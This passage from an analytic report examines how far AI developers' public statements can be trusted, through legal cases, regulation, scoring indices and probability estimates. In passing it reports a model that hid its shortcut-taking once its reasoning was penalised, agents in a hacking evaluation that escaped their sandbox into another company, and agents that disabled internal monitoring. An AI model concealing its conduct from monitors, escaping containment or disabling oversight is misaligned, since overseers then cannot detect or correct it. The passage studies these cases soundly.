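A company can also break its own rules by accident and then describe its practice wrongly. Many developers let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitor that text for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for admitting there that it cheated, the model may stop admitting it and go on cheating. Developers that rely on this monitoring therefore have reason not to penalise the written reasoning.

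Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that, in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the training had worked. Google used the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

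That last statement is about Google's policy, and the accident doesn't refute it. "We have never penalised a model's reasoning" would have been false.

OpenAI has made a similar correction. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, it admitted that over a period of months it broke one of its own safety rules for training reasoning models while training at least seven released GPT-5 models. OpenAI found the mistakes after it built an automated program to look for them. The safety organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's paper on the mistakes before OpenAI published it. If OpenAI told anyone during those months that it was following the rule, that statement was false, even if the speaker believed it.

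These corrections are harder to make than the ones Anthropic made to its system card for Claude Fable 5, where several figures had the wrong model's name. A careful reader can spot a mislabelled figure, but somebody has to inspect the training code to find a misplaced penalty. A company that reports such mistakes may therefore well have better controls than one that reports none.

### Concealment, late discovery and honest error

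Concealment means people in the company know about an event and keep it quiet to avoid the consequences. Late discovery means the company has the evidence but nobody there has understood it yet. An honest error is a mistake in what the company did or wrote that nobody there had noticed. All three can look the same from outside because the public learns months later that something was wrong.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would undermine it |
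|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Messages in which managers discuss the event and decide not to publish, for reasons of reputation or law | A plan to publish, with a real security reason for waiting |
| Late discovery | Alerts or transcripts that nobody opened, then a prompt report | An earlier message that describes the event correctly |
| Honest error | A fault in code or settings that nobody chose, and a correction that embarrasses the company | A warning from a colleague that somebody dismissed |

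The most useful record of when a company knew about an incident is the first message in which someone with the authority to act describes it correctly. A log entry from the day of the incident doesn't prove that anyone knew about it, because a large company's computers record far more than its staff read.

Anthropic seems to have discovered its four incidents late, and the two training mistakes look like honest errors. These judgments rest mainly on the companies' own accounts, which are unflattering enough to deserve some trust. The Hugging Face breach is more mixed, because OpenAI seems to have learned late that its agents were inside another company but knew in May that agents could get out. Failing to act on a warning is negligence rather than concealment.

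The wiki incident is the most likely case of concealment, but it remains unproved. OpenAI admits it did not disclose the incident, and Reuters reports that the leadership knew, but the reason for the nondisclosure is unknown. Staff may have been checking the facts or warning the wiki's owner, or they may have hoped that nobody would look at a forgotten website. OpenAI's published reports don't contain enough information to tell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that even the long technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The employees' messages from August would show which explanation is right, and California's lawsuit may be the first proceeding that can compel OpenAI to produce them.

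## What the law does when a statement is false

The United States has no general law against inaccurate descriptions of AI systems. Regulators mostly use a 1938 federal ban on deceiving consumers and similar state laws, such as the one California used to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A few governments have written rules specifically for AI, but these cover fewer statements and regulators have hardly used them.

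### How deception law works

The FTC enforces the national ban. Under the policy it has followed since 1983, it has to show three things:

1. The company stated something or left something out.
2. The statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect people's decisions about the product.

The FTC can show that a company's statement was deceptive without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or finding a customer who fell for it. Even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it misleads people by omission.

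Suppose Tarn promises clinics that it deletes every letter after 30 days, but keeps flagged letters for two years. The promise is a statement of fact, and a saved copy of the privacy policy proves that Tarn made it. A clinic manager would reasonably take "every letter" to include flagged ones. The promise is material because the letters contain medical details, and the FTC also presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers. The agency would still need evidence of what Tarn stored, which it can demand. It would not matter whether the person who wrote the policy knew about the flagged letters.

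Suppose Tarn's launch post says, "Safety is at the heart of everything we do, and we test our assistant rigorously." A former employee then reveals that the testing took one afternoon. Tarn can reply that the testing was still rigorous. US courts call such vague praise puffery, a boast they expect reasonable buyers to discount. "We believe our assistant is safe" is no easier to challenge, because it is an opinion, and the FTC would have to show that Tarn didn't hold it or had no reasonable basis for it.

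Materiality is also harder to show. The clinics may have chosen Tarn for its price, and an employer fooled by a forged sick note never bought anything from Tarn. The FTC needn't prove a particular sale depended on the assurance, but it must show the assurance was likely to influence somebody's choice. Like the employer, Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander rather than as a customer who had trusted OpenAI's description of its sandboxes.

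A company loses most of this protection when it makes a specific claim. "A review board outside the product team approved this release" is a statement of fact, and the board's minutes could prove it false.

#### What the FTC can do about it

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the ban on deception, so a first case usually ends with an order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way of recovering customers' money. These limits help explain why Workado paid nothing over its AI detector. Amazon's $25 million penalty was possible under a separate law that protects children's data. Once a company is under an order, each violation of it can cost the company more than $50,000.

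Even a large judgment may bring in little money. The FTC accused Air AI, a start-up, of taking roughly $19 million from customers with false claims about earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but Air AI's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

### What California's act forbids

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or about how they manage that risk. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework. The text is in AGORA's *California SB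 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies.

The act doesn't cover most of the statements that people check, because it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A false benchmark score or a false promise to delete data would normally fall outside the act.

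SB 53 excuses a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If an employee honestly says that a sandbox has never leaked, but nobody has checked the logs, the company could still fail the reasonableness requirement. Deception law has no equivalent exception, so an honest and reasonable mistake may break that law but not SB 53.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the act but faces no fine under it. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly lists late amendments that weakened the bill by reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause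 harm.

#### Why OpenAI reportedly didn't have to report the breach

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to KQED, the duty to report did not cover the Hugging Face breach because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and because the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

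The explanation about harm is sound, as far as anyone knows. The explanation about evaluations is less certain, because only one of the act's four definitions of an incident excludes them. That definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to tempt a model to deceive OpenAI.

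OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the agents deceived the company, and exploiting a software flaw may not count as deception. The agents' conduct would also have had to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that both conditions were met, and OpenAI could reasonably dispute both. The agents Boone mentions that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI come closer to this definition because they were in internal use at the time.

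### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The EU AI Act, by contrast, penalizes misleading answers to officials' questions. A false launch post doesn't trigger those penalties, though EU consumer law may still apply.

| Law | False information it covers | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Statements to anyone about catastrophic risk or compliance with a safety framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
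| RAISE Act | False statements by large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 for these fines |
| EU AI Act, replies to national authorities and certification bodies | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to their requests | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies | 2 August 2025 |

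The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model only if it shows intent or negligence. The maximum fine rises with the company's revenue, whereas the American maximums are the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue and one with $50 billion.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, commits the company not to deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

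The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore the act (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

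OpenAI had already given its reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In a note there, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, but admitted in the same card that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. It also said that its internal monitoring did not run in real time, so it could not prevent harm in the way the safeguards would need to.

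The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's own account and cites two other commentators who agreed with Calvin.

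An interpretation written before the dispute is more useful, because its author had no side to take. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the consequences of High cybersecurity capability. For large-scale internal use, it listed misalignment safeguards, followed by the word "probably". Listing the safeguards favours the Midas Project's reading, but the "probably" suggests that the text wasn't entirely clear even before OpenAI had a reason to call it ambiguous.

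SB 53 treats a misleading statement about a framework and a failure to follow the framework as separate violations. OpenAI has a decent defence against the charge of misleading the public, because on the day of the release it disclosed its interpretation and the weakness of its monitoring. Gallagher objects that OpenAI says in the card's introduction that it is "activating the associated safeguards" but doesn't qualify this until page 29. Even so, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI.

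That exception covers only statements. If the framework required the safeguards and OpenAI didn't have them, nothing in the text of SB 53 excuses an honest misreading. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework means.

As far as is publicly known, no court has been asked to rule under the act. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned in July, after the Hugging Face breach, whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. California's November lawsuit over the breach didn't test the act either, since the California Attorney General's Office cited other laws in the complaint's caption. The Midas Project's accusation remains "alleged and unresolved".

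### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's deception law. The Florida Attorney General's Office calls it the first lawsuit of its kind by a state. The office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. Florida wants a court to stop the allegedly deceptive practices and hold Altman personally liable.

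Some of the marketing quoted in the complaint would support a deception claim much better than the rest. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" describes an aim, so it will be hard to prove false. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is more specific, but OpenAI can call it a figure of speech. Florida has a better chance with the assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, because a parent might rely on them when deciding whether to let a child use it.

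Florida also has a claim based on omission, alleging that OpenAI's advertisements promoted ChatGPT for managing health care, repairing cars and running a farm without disclosing that it can be wrong. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT's screen warns users about mistakes. The court may have to decide whether a warning inside the product corrects the impression the advertisements created.

As evidence of unreliability, the complaint cites a study in which about 45% of chatbot answers about world events contained errors. The study covered several companies' products, so the figure isn't an error rate for ChatGPT, let alone for the newer models it now uses.

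Florida's accusations remain unproven, and no ruling on them has become public. According to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, a group of state attorneys general filed another consumer protection suit on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

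On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses before deciding whether to sue. Curi reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC can therefore compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

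The FTC has not announced a complaint against either company in this investigation, and a subpoena is not an accusation. The agency may decide not to act. CFO Dive notes that in late 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, and cited a White House plan to remove legal burdens on AI innovation.

### When a penalty deters

A company that calculates coldly will avoid a false statement only if the expected loss exceeds the gain:

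p × L > G

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the false statement and penalizes the company for it, L is what the company then loses, and G is what it gains from the statement. Suppose a false safety assurance would bring in an extra $20 million.

| What the company loses if caught | Total loss | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | Even 100% is not enough |
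| The same fine, plus the $20 million gain | $21 million | More than 95% |
| The same fine, plus $99 million from lost customers and a delayed product | $100 million | More than 20% |
| A fine of $300 million | $300 million | More than about 7% |

If the $1 million fine is the only penalty, a company that gains $20 million from a false statement still comes out $19 million ahead, even if it is certain to be caught. A $300 million fine would outweigh that gain on average if the chance of being caught were above about 6.7% (20 divided by 300). The EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of that size against a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, but only if the company had misled the Commission or broken another rule that carries the 3% fine.

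SB 53's limit applies to each violation, so how a court counts violations could matter more than the limit itself. If each misleading document counted separately and detection were certain, the penalties for 21 documents could exceed the $20 million gain. At a 50% chance of detection, it would take 41 documents.

Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion, as OpenAI was. But the fine should be compared with what the company gains from the false statement, not with its valuation. If detection were likely enough, the same fine would deter even a very rich company from a false statement worth $100,000 to it. A claim that helps sell a product to hundreds of millions of people is probably worth far more than $1 million, however, so Gallagher's conclusion holds for the statements that matter most.

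California wants OpenAI to hand over its profits, but that remedy alone can't deter false statements. If a company loses only what it gained, and only when it is caught, it can't expect to end up worse off than if it had been honest.

Loss of reputation and court orders can hurt a developer much more than a fine. Customers can leave without waiting for a court ruling, but only if they hear about the false statement and have another company to switch to. They may also leave over an accusation that turns out to be wrong. A court order that stops a developer from testing or selling a model could easily cost it more than any fine in SB 53, especially if its competitors continue.

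The chance of detection depends heavily on the type of statement. If a company gains $20 million from a false benchmark score and outsiders have a 50% chance of catching it, the loss when caught must exceed $40 million to deter the company. If the company gains the same amount from falsely claiming that a review board met, and outsiders have a 2% chance of discovering that it didn't, the loss must exceed $1 billion.

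Raising the chance of detection may be more practical than raising the fine. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Very high fines could make detection harder, because they give managers more reason to keep bad news out of writing.

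The calculation also assumes that somebody weighed the gain against the risk. If an engineer forgot about the flagged letters, nobody at Tarn did so. A penalty can prevent that kind of error only by making it worthwhile for Tarn to check its statements before publishing them.

### Whether liability makes companies disclose less

A company can avoid all these penalties by keeping quiet. Under SB 53, an executive who speaks frankly about catastrophic risk might say something the state considers misleading, and can avoid that by declining to discuss the subject. Deception law likewise makes it safer for a company to say "we take safety seriously" than to make a claim with a number in it. If lawyers remove every specific claim, the public gets fewer false statements but also less useful information.

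Gallagher describes a case in which Anthropic may have promised less because SB 53 would make its promises enforceable. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher considers the legal version much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it.

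Anthropic's later decision to drop its commitment to pause development is weaker evidence for the theory. That commitment was in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, attributed the change to competitors that were "blazing ahead".

Binding commitments can also distort the tests they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting those capabilities could have forced a slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

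One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects certain statements from penalties. SB 53's good-faith exception is a modest one. Legislators could go further and reduce the legal penalty for a company that corrects its own mistake before anyone else finds it. That would have rewarded Google for disclosing its misplaced training penalty. Without the deadline, a company could wait until a journalist called before admitting a mistake and still get the reduction.

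The law can also require reporting, which makes silence a violation too. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Failing to publish them carries the same maximum penalty as making a false statement. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

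The usefulness of reporting rules still depends on which events they cover. Curi reports that in October the Trump administration's AI task force announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. An announcement may be harder to enforce than a statute, though. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual, anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If KQED's reading of the act is right, that report wouldn't have to include an event like the Hugging Face breach.

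## Estimating how reliable self-reports are

The known cases show that AI companies' self-reports are sometimes false or misleading, but not how often. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of the accurate statements, which nobody has made. An accurate sentence in a system card doesn't lead to a lawsuit, a news story or a correction, so its accuracy goes unrecorded.

Nobody knows the full number of false statements either, since outsiders learn of one only if somebody checks it. If companies make N statements, a share f of them are false, and outsiders expose a share d of the false ones, the number of known cases is:

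N × f × d

Ten known cases among 1,000 statements fit very different values of f and d:

| Share of statements that are false | False statements | Share of those exposed | Known cases | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | All | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | One in five | 10 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | One in 20 | 10 | 190 |

A reader who has only the list of ten cases can't tell which row describes the industry.

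Some kinds of inaccurate statements are exposed more often than others, so a list of known cases contains too many that were easy to check or that somebody had a reason to sue over, and too few about internal controls.

Using the share of *checked* statements that failed would be just as wrong, because people tend to check what they already doubt, and those statements are probably false more often than the rest. Cloudflare, for example, built its decoy websites after customers had complained about Perplexity.

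A fair estimate needs a random sample. Researchers who checked a random sample of 200 statements from companies' documents would expect to find about two false ones if the true error rate were 1%, ten if it were 5% and 40 if it were 20%. The sample would be easy to draw but hard to check, because many of the statements could be settled only with the company's records. Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores comes close to such a sample, since it covered one model per developer whether or not anyone suspected the score was wrong. But a low error rate on a test that any rival can repeat is weak evidence about the accuracy of statements that no outsider can check.

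### Why open companies can look worse

Known cases are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that publishes more gives outsiders more to check. Suppose Tarn publishes 300 checkable statements and 2% are false, while a rival publishes 20 and 10% are false. If outsiders expose half of the false ones, Tarn has three known cases and the rival has one. Counting known cases makes Tarn look three times worse, although its statements are false only a fifth as often.

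Attention from journalists has the same effect. If they watched Tarn closely enough to expose all six of its false statements, the comparison would be six to one.

Some companies publish so little about risk that they can hardly be caught making a false claim. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies in their transparency index published capability test results alongside their models. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. The launch documents of the other nine therefore contain no risk results to check.

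Incident reports allow a rough test of this distortion. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed or confirmed that their models reached outside systems during tests. They hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which outside experts graded the safety practices of nine companies on evidence gathered before most of these disclosures. If disclosure and grades were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of these four companies taking the top four places. If known incidents were a good guide to carelessness, these companies should have the weakest safety practices.

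Another possible explanation for the match is that these companies run more hacking tests on stronger models than most of the other five do, and so may really have had more escapes. The count also depends on what qualifies as an escape. KQED's July count of disclosed escapes did not include an incident at Alibaba Cloud that, according to the institute's reviewers, involved "agentic behaviors without permission". Still, the evidence gives little reason to think the companies with no disclosed escapes are the careful ones, since three of those five got failing grades.

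### Scoring every company on the same list

Some researchers avoid the selection problem by scoring every company on every item of a fixed list. This gives them genuine percentages or averages, but none is the percentage of statements that were false.

#### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored each company on all of them, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53.3% of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13.3%.

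A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document, so the scores don't show that the companies broke nearly half of their promises. For seven of the eight commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero.

A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise. All the evidence came from the companies themselves, and the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking because they had no such content to watermark.

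The scores also involved a good deal of judgment. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

The paper gives two different averages for the commitment on model weights, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. Only 17% is consistent with the rest of the paper. The 16 companies were scored on three criteria, so 48 points were available. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored all three points, so the other five scored at most two each, or ten points in total, which is 20.8%.

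A promise to publish something is much easier to score, because the published document is the proof. Seven of the nine companies in the safety index promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, among other commitments. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, and Z.ai and Mistral had not. Five out of seven is a true rate of kept promises, but it covers only one promise. Failing to publish doesn't necessarily mean that Z.ai and Mistral made a false statement, though they would have if they never intended to publish a framework or later said they had one.

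#### What the transparency index counts

Two of the researchers on the White House study also worked on the transparency index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses. The index doesn't test whether the information is accurate. On some items, a company can earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

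A low score therefore means that a company disclosed little. A company that published nothing would score zero without having said anything false, and one that published 95 invented answers might score 95 until someone discovered that they were invented.

The score also reflects how much work a company put into reporting. The researchers asked companies to submit a report on all 100 items and compiled the reports themselves for six important companies that didn't. The companies' own reports scored about twice as high on average as the ones the researchers compiled. One reason is that companies used their reports to release information no outsider could have found. The companies that declined may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues looked at six items that depend on something already public, such as a model's terms of use, so who wrote the report shouldn't affect the score. On those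 items, the companies that had submitted reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, so part of the gap seems to come from secrecy.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, so the average scores for the two years are hard to compare. But some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, though neither change made an earlier statement false.

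#### Grades for safety and weakened pledges

The safety index measures expert opinion. Seven specialists graded the nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The graders could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not every grader covered every area. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

The index can't detect a false statement that nobody has exposed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful", so a company could raise its grade with a convincing falsehood. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey, and their answers are self-reports too. OpenAI's entry, which cites the survey, records no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Yet OpenAI's governance framework, dated May 2026, has a section on reporting such incidents. The institute sent the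 survey on 20 April, so OpenAI may have answered before it finished the framework, but a reader of the index would get the wrong idea of OpenAI's rules.

The institute also has its own views. One indicator records whether a company answered the survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company that disagrees with that call could lose marks without being any less honest.

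Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the index's finding that companies have weakened their pledges to pause development. According to the index, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to *consider* pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also backtracked.

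These four are among only five companies in the index that have published a safety framework, so the retreat is widespread. This is a good reason to discount promises about what a company will do under pressure. But a company that weakens a pledge makes a false statement only if it keeps citing the old version.

### How far a statement should move a reader

Without a measured error rate, a reader can still estimate how reliable a statement is by asking how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. The reader can then use the answer to calculate a numerical estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

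Suppose a clinic manager thinks there is an 80% chance that Tarn's safeguards against forged sick notes work. Tarn then announces, "Our safeguards work." Assume that a company would say this with probability 0.98 if its safeguards worked and 0.70 if they didn't. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that the safeguards work, given the announcement, is:

(0.80 × 0.98) / (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.784 / 0.924 ≈ 0.85

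The announcement raises the manager's estimate from 80% to only about 85%, because most companies with failing safeguards would have said the same thing. The guess of 0.70 for those companies isn't especially cynical, since some of them would make the announcement in good faith because their monitoring had missed the failures.

If the inputs were right, about 15 of every 100 such announcements would be false. A list of known cases isn't enough to calculate this error rate.

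Tarn could also have said nothing, or admitted that its safeguards had failed. The table adds made-up probabilities for those two cases so that each middle column sums to 1.

| What Tarn does | Probability if the safeguards work | Probability if they don't | Manager's estimate afterwards, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says they work | 0.98 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Says nothing | 0.01 | 0.10 | 29% |
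| Admits they failed | 0.01 | 0.20 | 17% |

The admission lowers the estimate by 63 points, while the reassurance raised it by five. A company with sound safeguards has almost no reason to announce that they failed, so an admission nearly always reflects a real failure. On these inputs, a company whose safeguards don't work is 20 times as likely to make the admission as one whose safeguards do, while a company with working safeguards is only 1.4 times as likely to give the reassurance as one without them.

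A company's silence also lowers the estimate sharply here, but only because the example assumes that nearly every company with working safeguards would advertise them. That may be true of safeguards in general, but it is not true of the details of how a company protects its model weights, which a careful company might keep private.

#### Changing the inputs

The result for the reassurance depends mostly on how readily a company with failing safeguards would offer it. The next table keeps the 0.98 fixed and varies the other two inputs.

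| Probability of the statement if it is false | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 0.35 | 74% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 98% | 99% |

In the top row, companies make the statement as often when it is false as when it is true, so it is no evidence either way. In the bottom row, a reader who started at 50% would be 91% confident that the statement is true after reading it.

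Making a statement more specific can move it down the table, because specific claims are easier to refute and more likely to bring a penalty. Tarn might announce that outside testers held 400 conversations with the assistant and got 12 convincing forged notes. Fewer companies would make this claim, even among those with good safeguards, because many won't have paid for such a test. If the claim had a probability of 0.60 when the safeguards worked and 0.05 when they didn't, it would be 12 times as likely from a company with working safeguards. That ratio matters more than the size of either probability, and it would raise the manager's estimate from 80% to 98%.

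Admissions also vary in how strongly they suggest that safeguards failed. Some companies publish every brief failure, including ones that their safeguards caught a minute later. If such a company would report a failure with probability 0.10 when its safeguards worked overall and 0.20 when they didn't, the report would lower the manager's estimate only from 80% to 67%. A reader who gives every admission the same weight will therefore be too hard on the companies that admit the most.

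When those companies report nothing, their silence is stronger evidence that nothing happened. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model escaped during a company's tests last year, and the company has reported no escapes. If the company publishes 90% of its escapes, the chance that it had one falls to 9%. If it publishes 10%, the chance falls only to 47%. OpenAI's deadlines for publishing misaligned behaviour could therefore make its silence more reassuring than it was in July, at least for the incidents they cover.

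Repeating a claim doesn't necessarily add evidence, because a company that would say something once, true or not, would probably say it five times. Suppose Tarn says that its safeguards work in its launch post, system card and safety framework, in an interview, and in a letter to a senator. A manager who treated these as five independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1.4 five times and end up at 96%. If all five statements rest on the same internal test, the manager should stay at 85%.

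## Choosing which statements need outside verification

A thorough audit of a large AI developer takes months of work by people who are in short supply, so nobody can verify every sentence in a 200-page system card. Three questions help a customer, insurer or regulator choose:

1. How bad would it be if the statement were false?
2. Can an outsider test it without the company's help?
3. Does the company gain from error in one direction?

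An auditor with inside access is worth the cost when outsiders can't test a statement and people could be badly hurt if it is false. If outsiders can test the statement, they should, and nobody needs to pay for an audit. If they can't, but a false statement would do little harm, precise wording and the company's legal liability are usually enough protection.

The third question helps decide who should design the test. If a mistake would benefit the company, as a mistakenly low score on a hacking test would, the checker should run new tests instead of reviewing the company's. The checker can leave admissions against the company's interest until last, such as a statement that its model has crossed a weapons threshold.

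| Statement | Harm if it is false | Can an outsider test it? | Which error pays? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model scores 94% on this benchmark" | Buyers choose a worse product | Yes, if the benchmark is public | Too high a score | Rerun the benchmark |
| "We delete every letter after 30 days" | Medical details leak, and nobody can make them private again | Barely | Keeping too much | Search the company's storage |
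| "Our model refuses 99% of requests for bomb plans" | Possibly deaths | Yes, with an ordinary account | Counting refusals generously | Repeated outside tests, some of them covert |
| "Our model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon" | Possibly thousands of deaths | Only partly, because safeguards hide the ability | Testing too weakly | An audit with the safeguards off and the auditor's own tests |
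| "We monitor all our internal models" | Possibly an escape that nobody notices in time | No | Not looking | Continuing access to logs, staff and computing records |

The retention promise is easier to check than it looks once the auditor has access to Tarn's systems. The auditor could create 50 letters, each with a nonsense phrase that appears nowhere else, delete them as an ordinary clinic would, wait 30 days and search Tarn's storage for the phrases. If none turn up, the promise probably holds for the places searched. The test would miss a copy in a database that Tarn never mentioned.

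Outsiders don't need a company's permission to test which requests its system refuses, but the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research if the researchers follow established practice.

### From public tests to technical proof

How much access a checker needs depends on the statement. For example, Tarn claims that it monitors its internal models, but public testing provides no evidence about whether it does.

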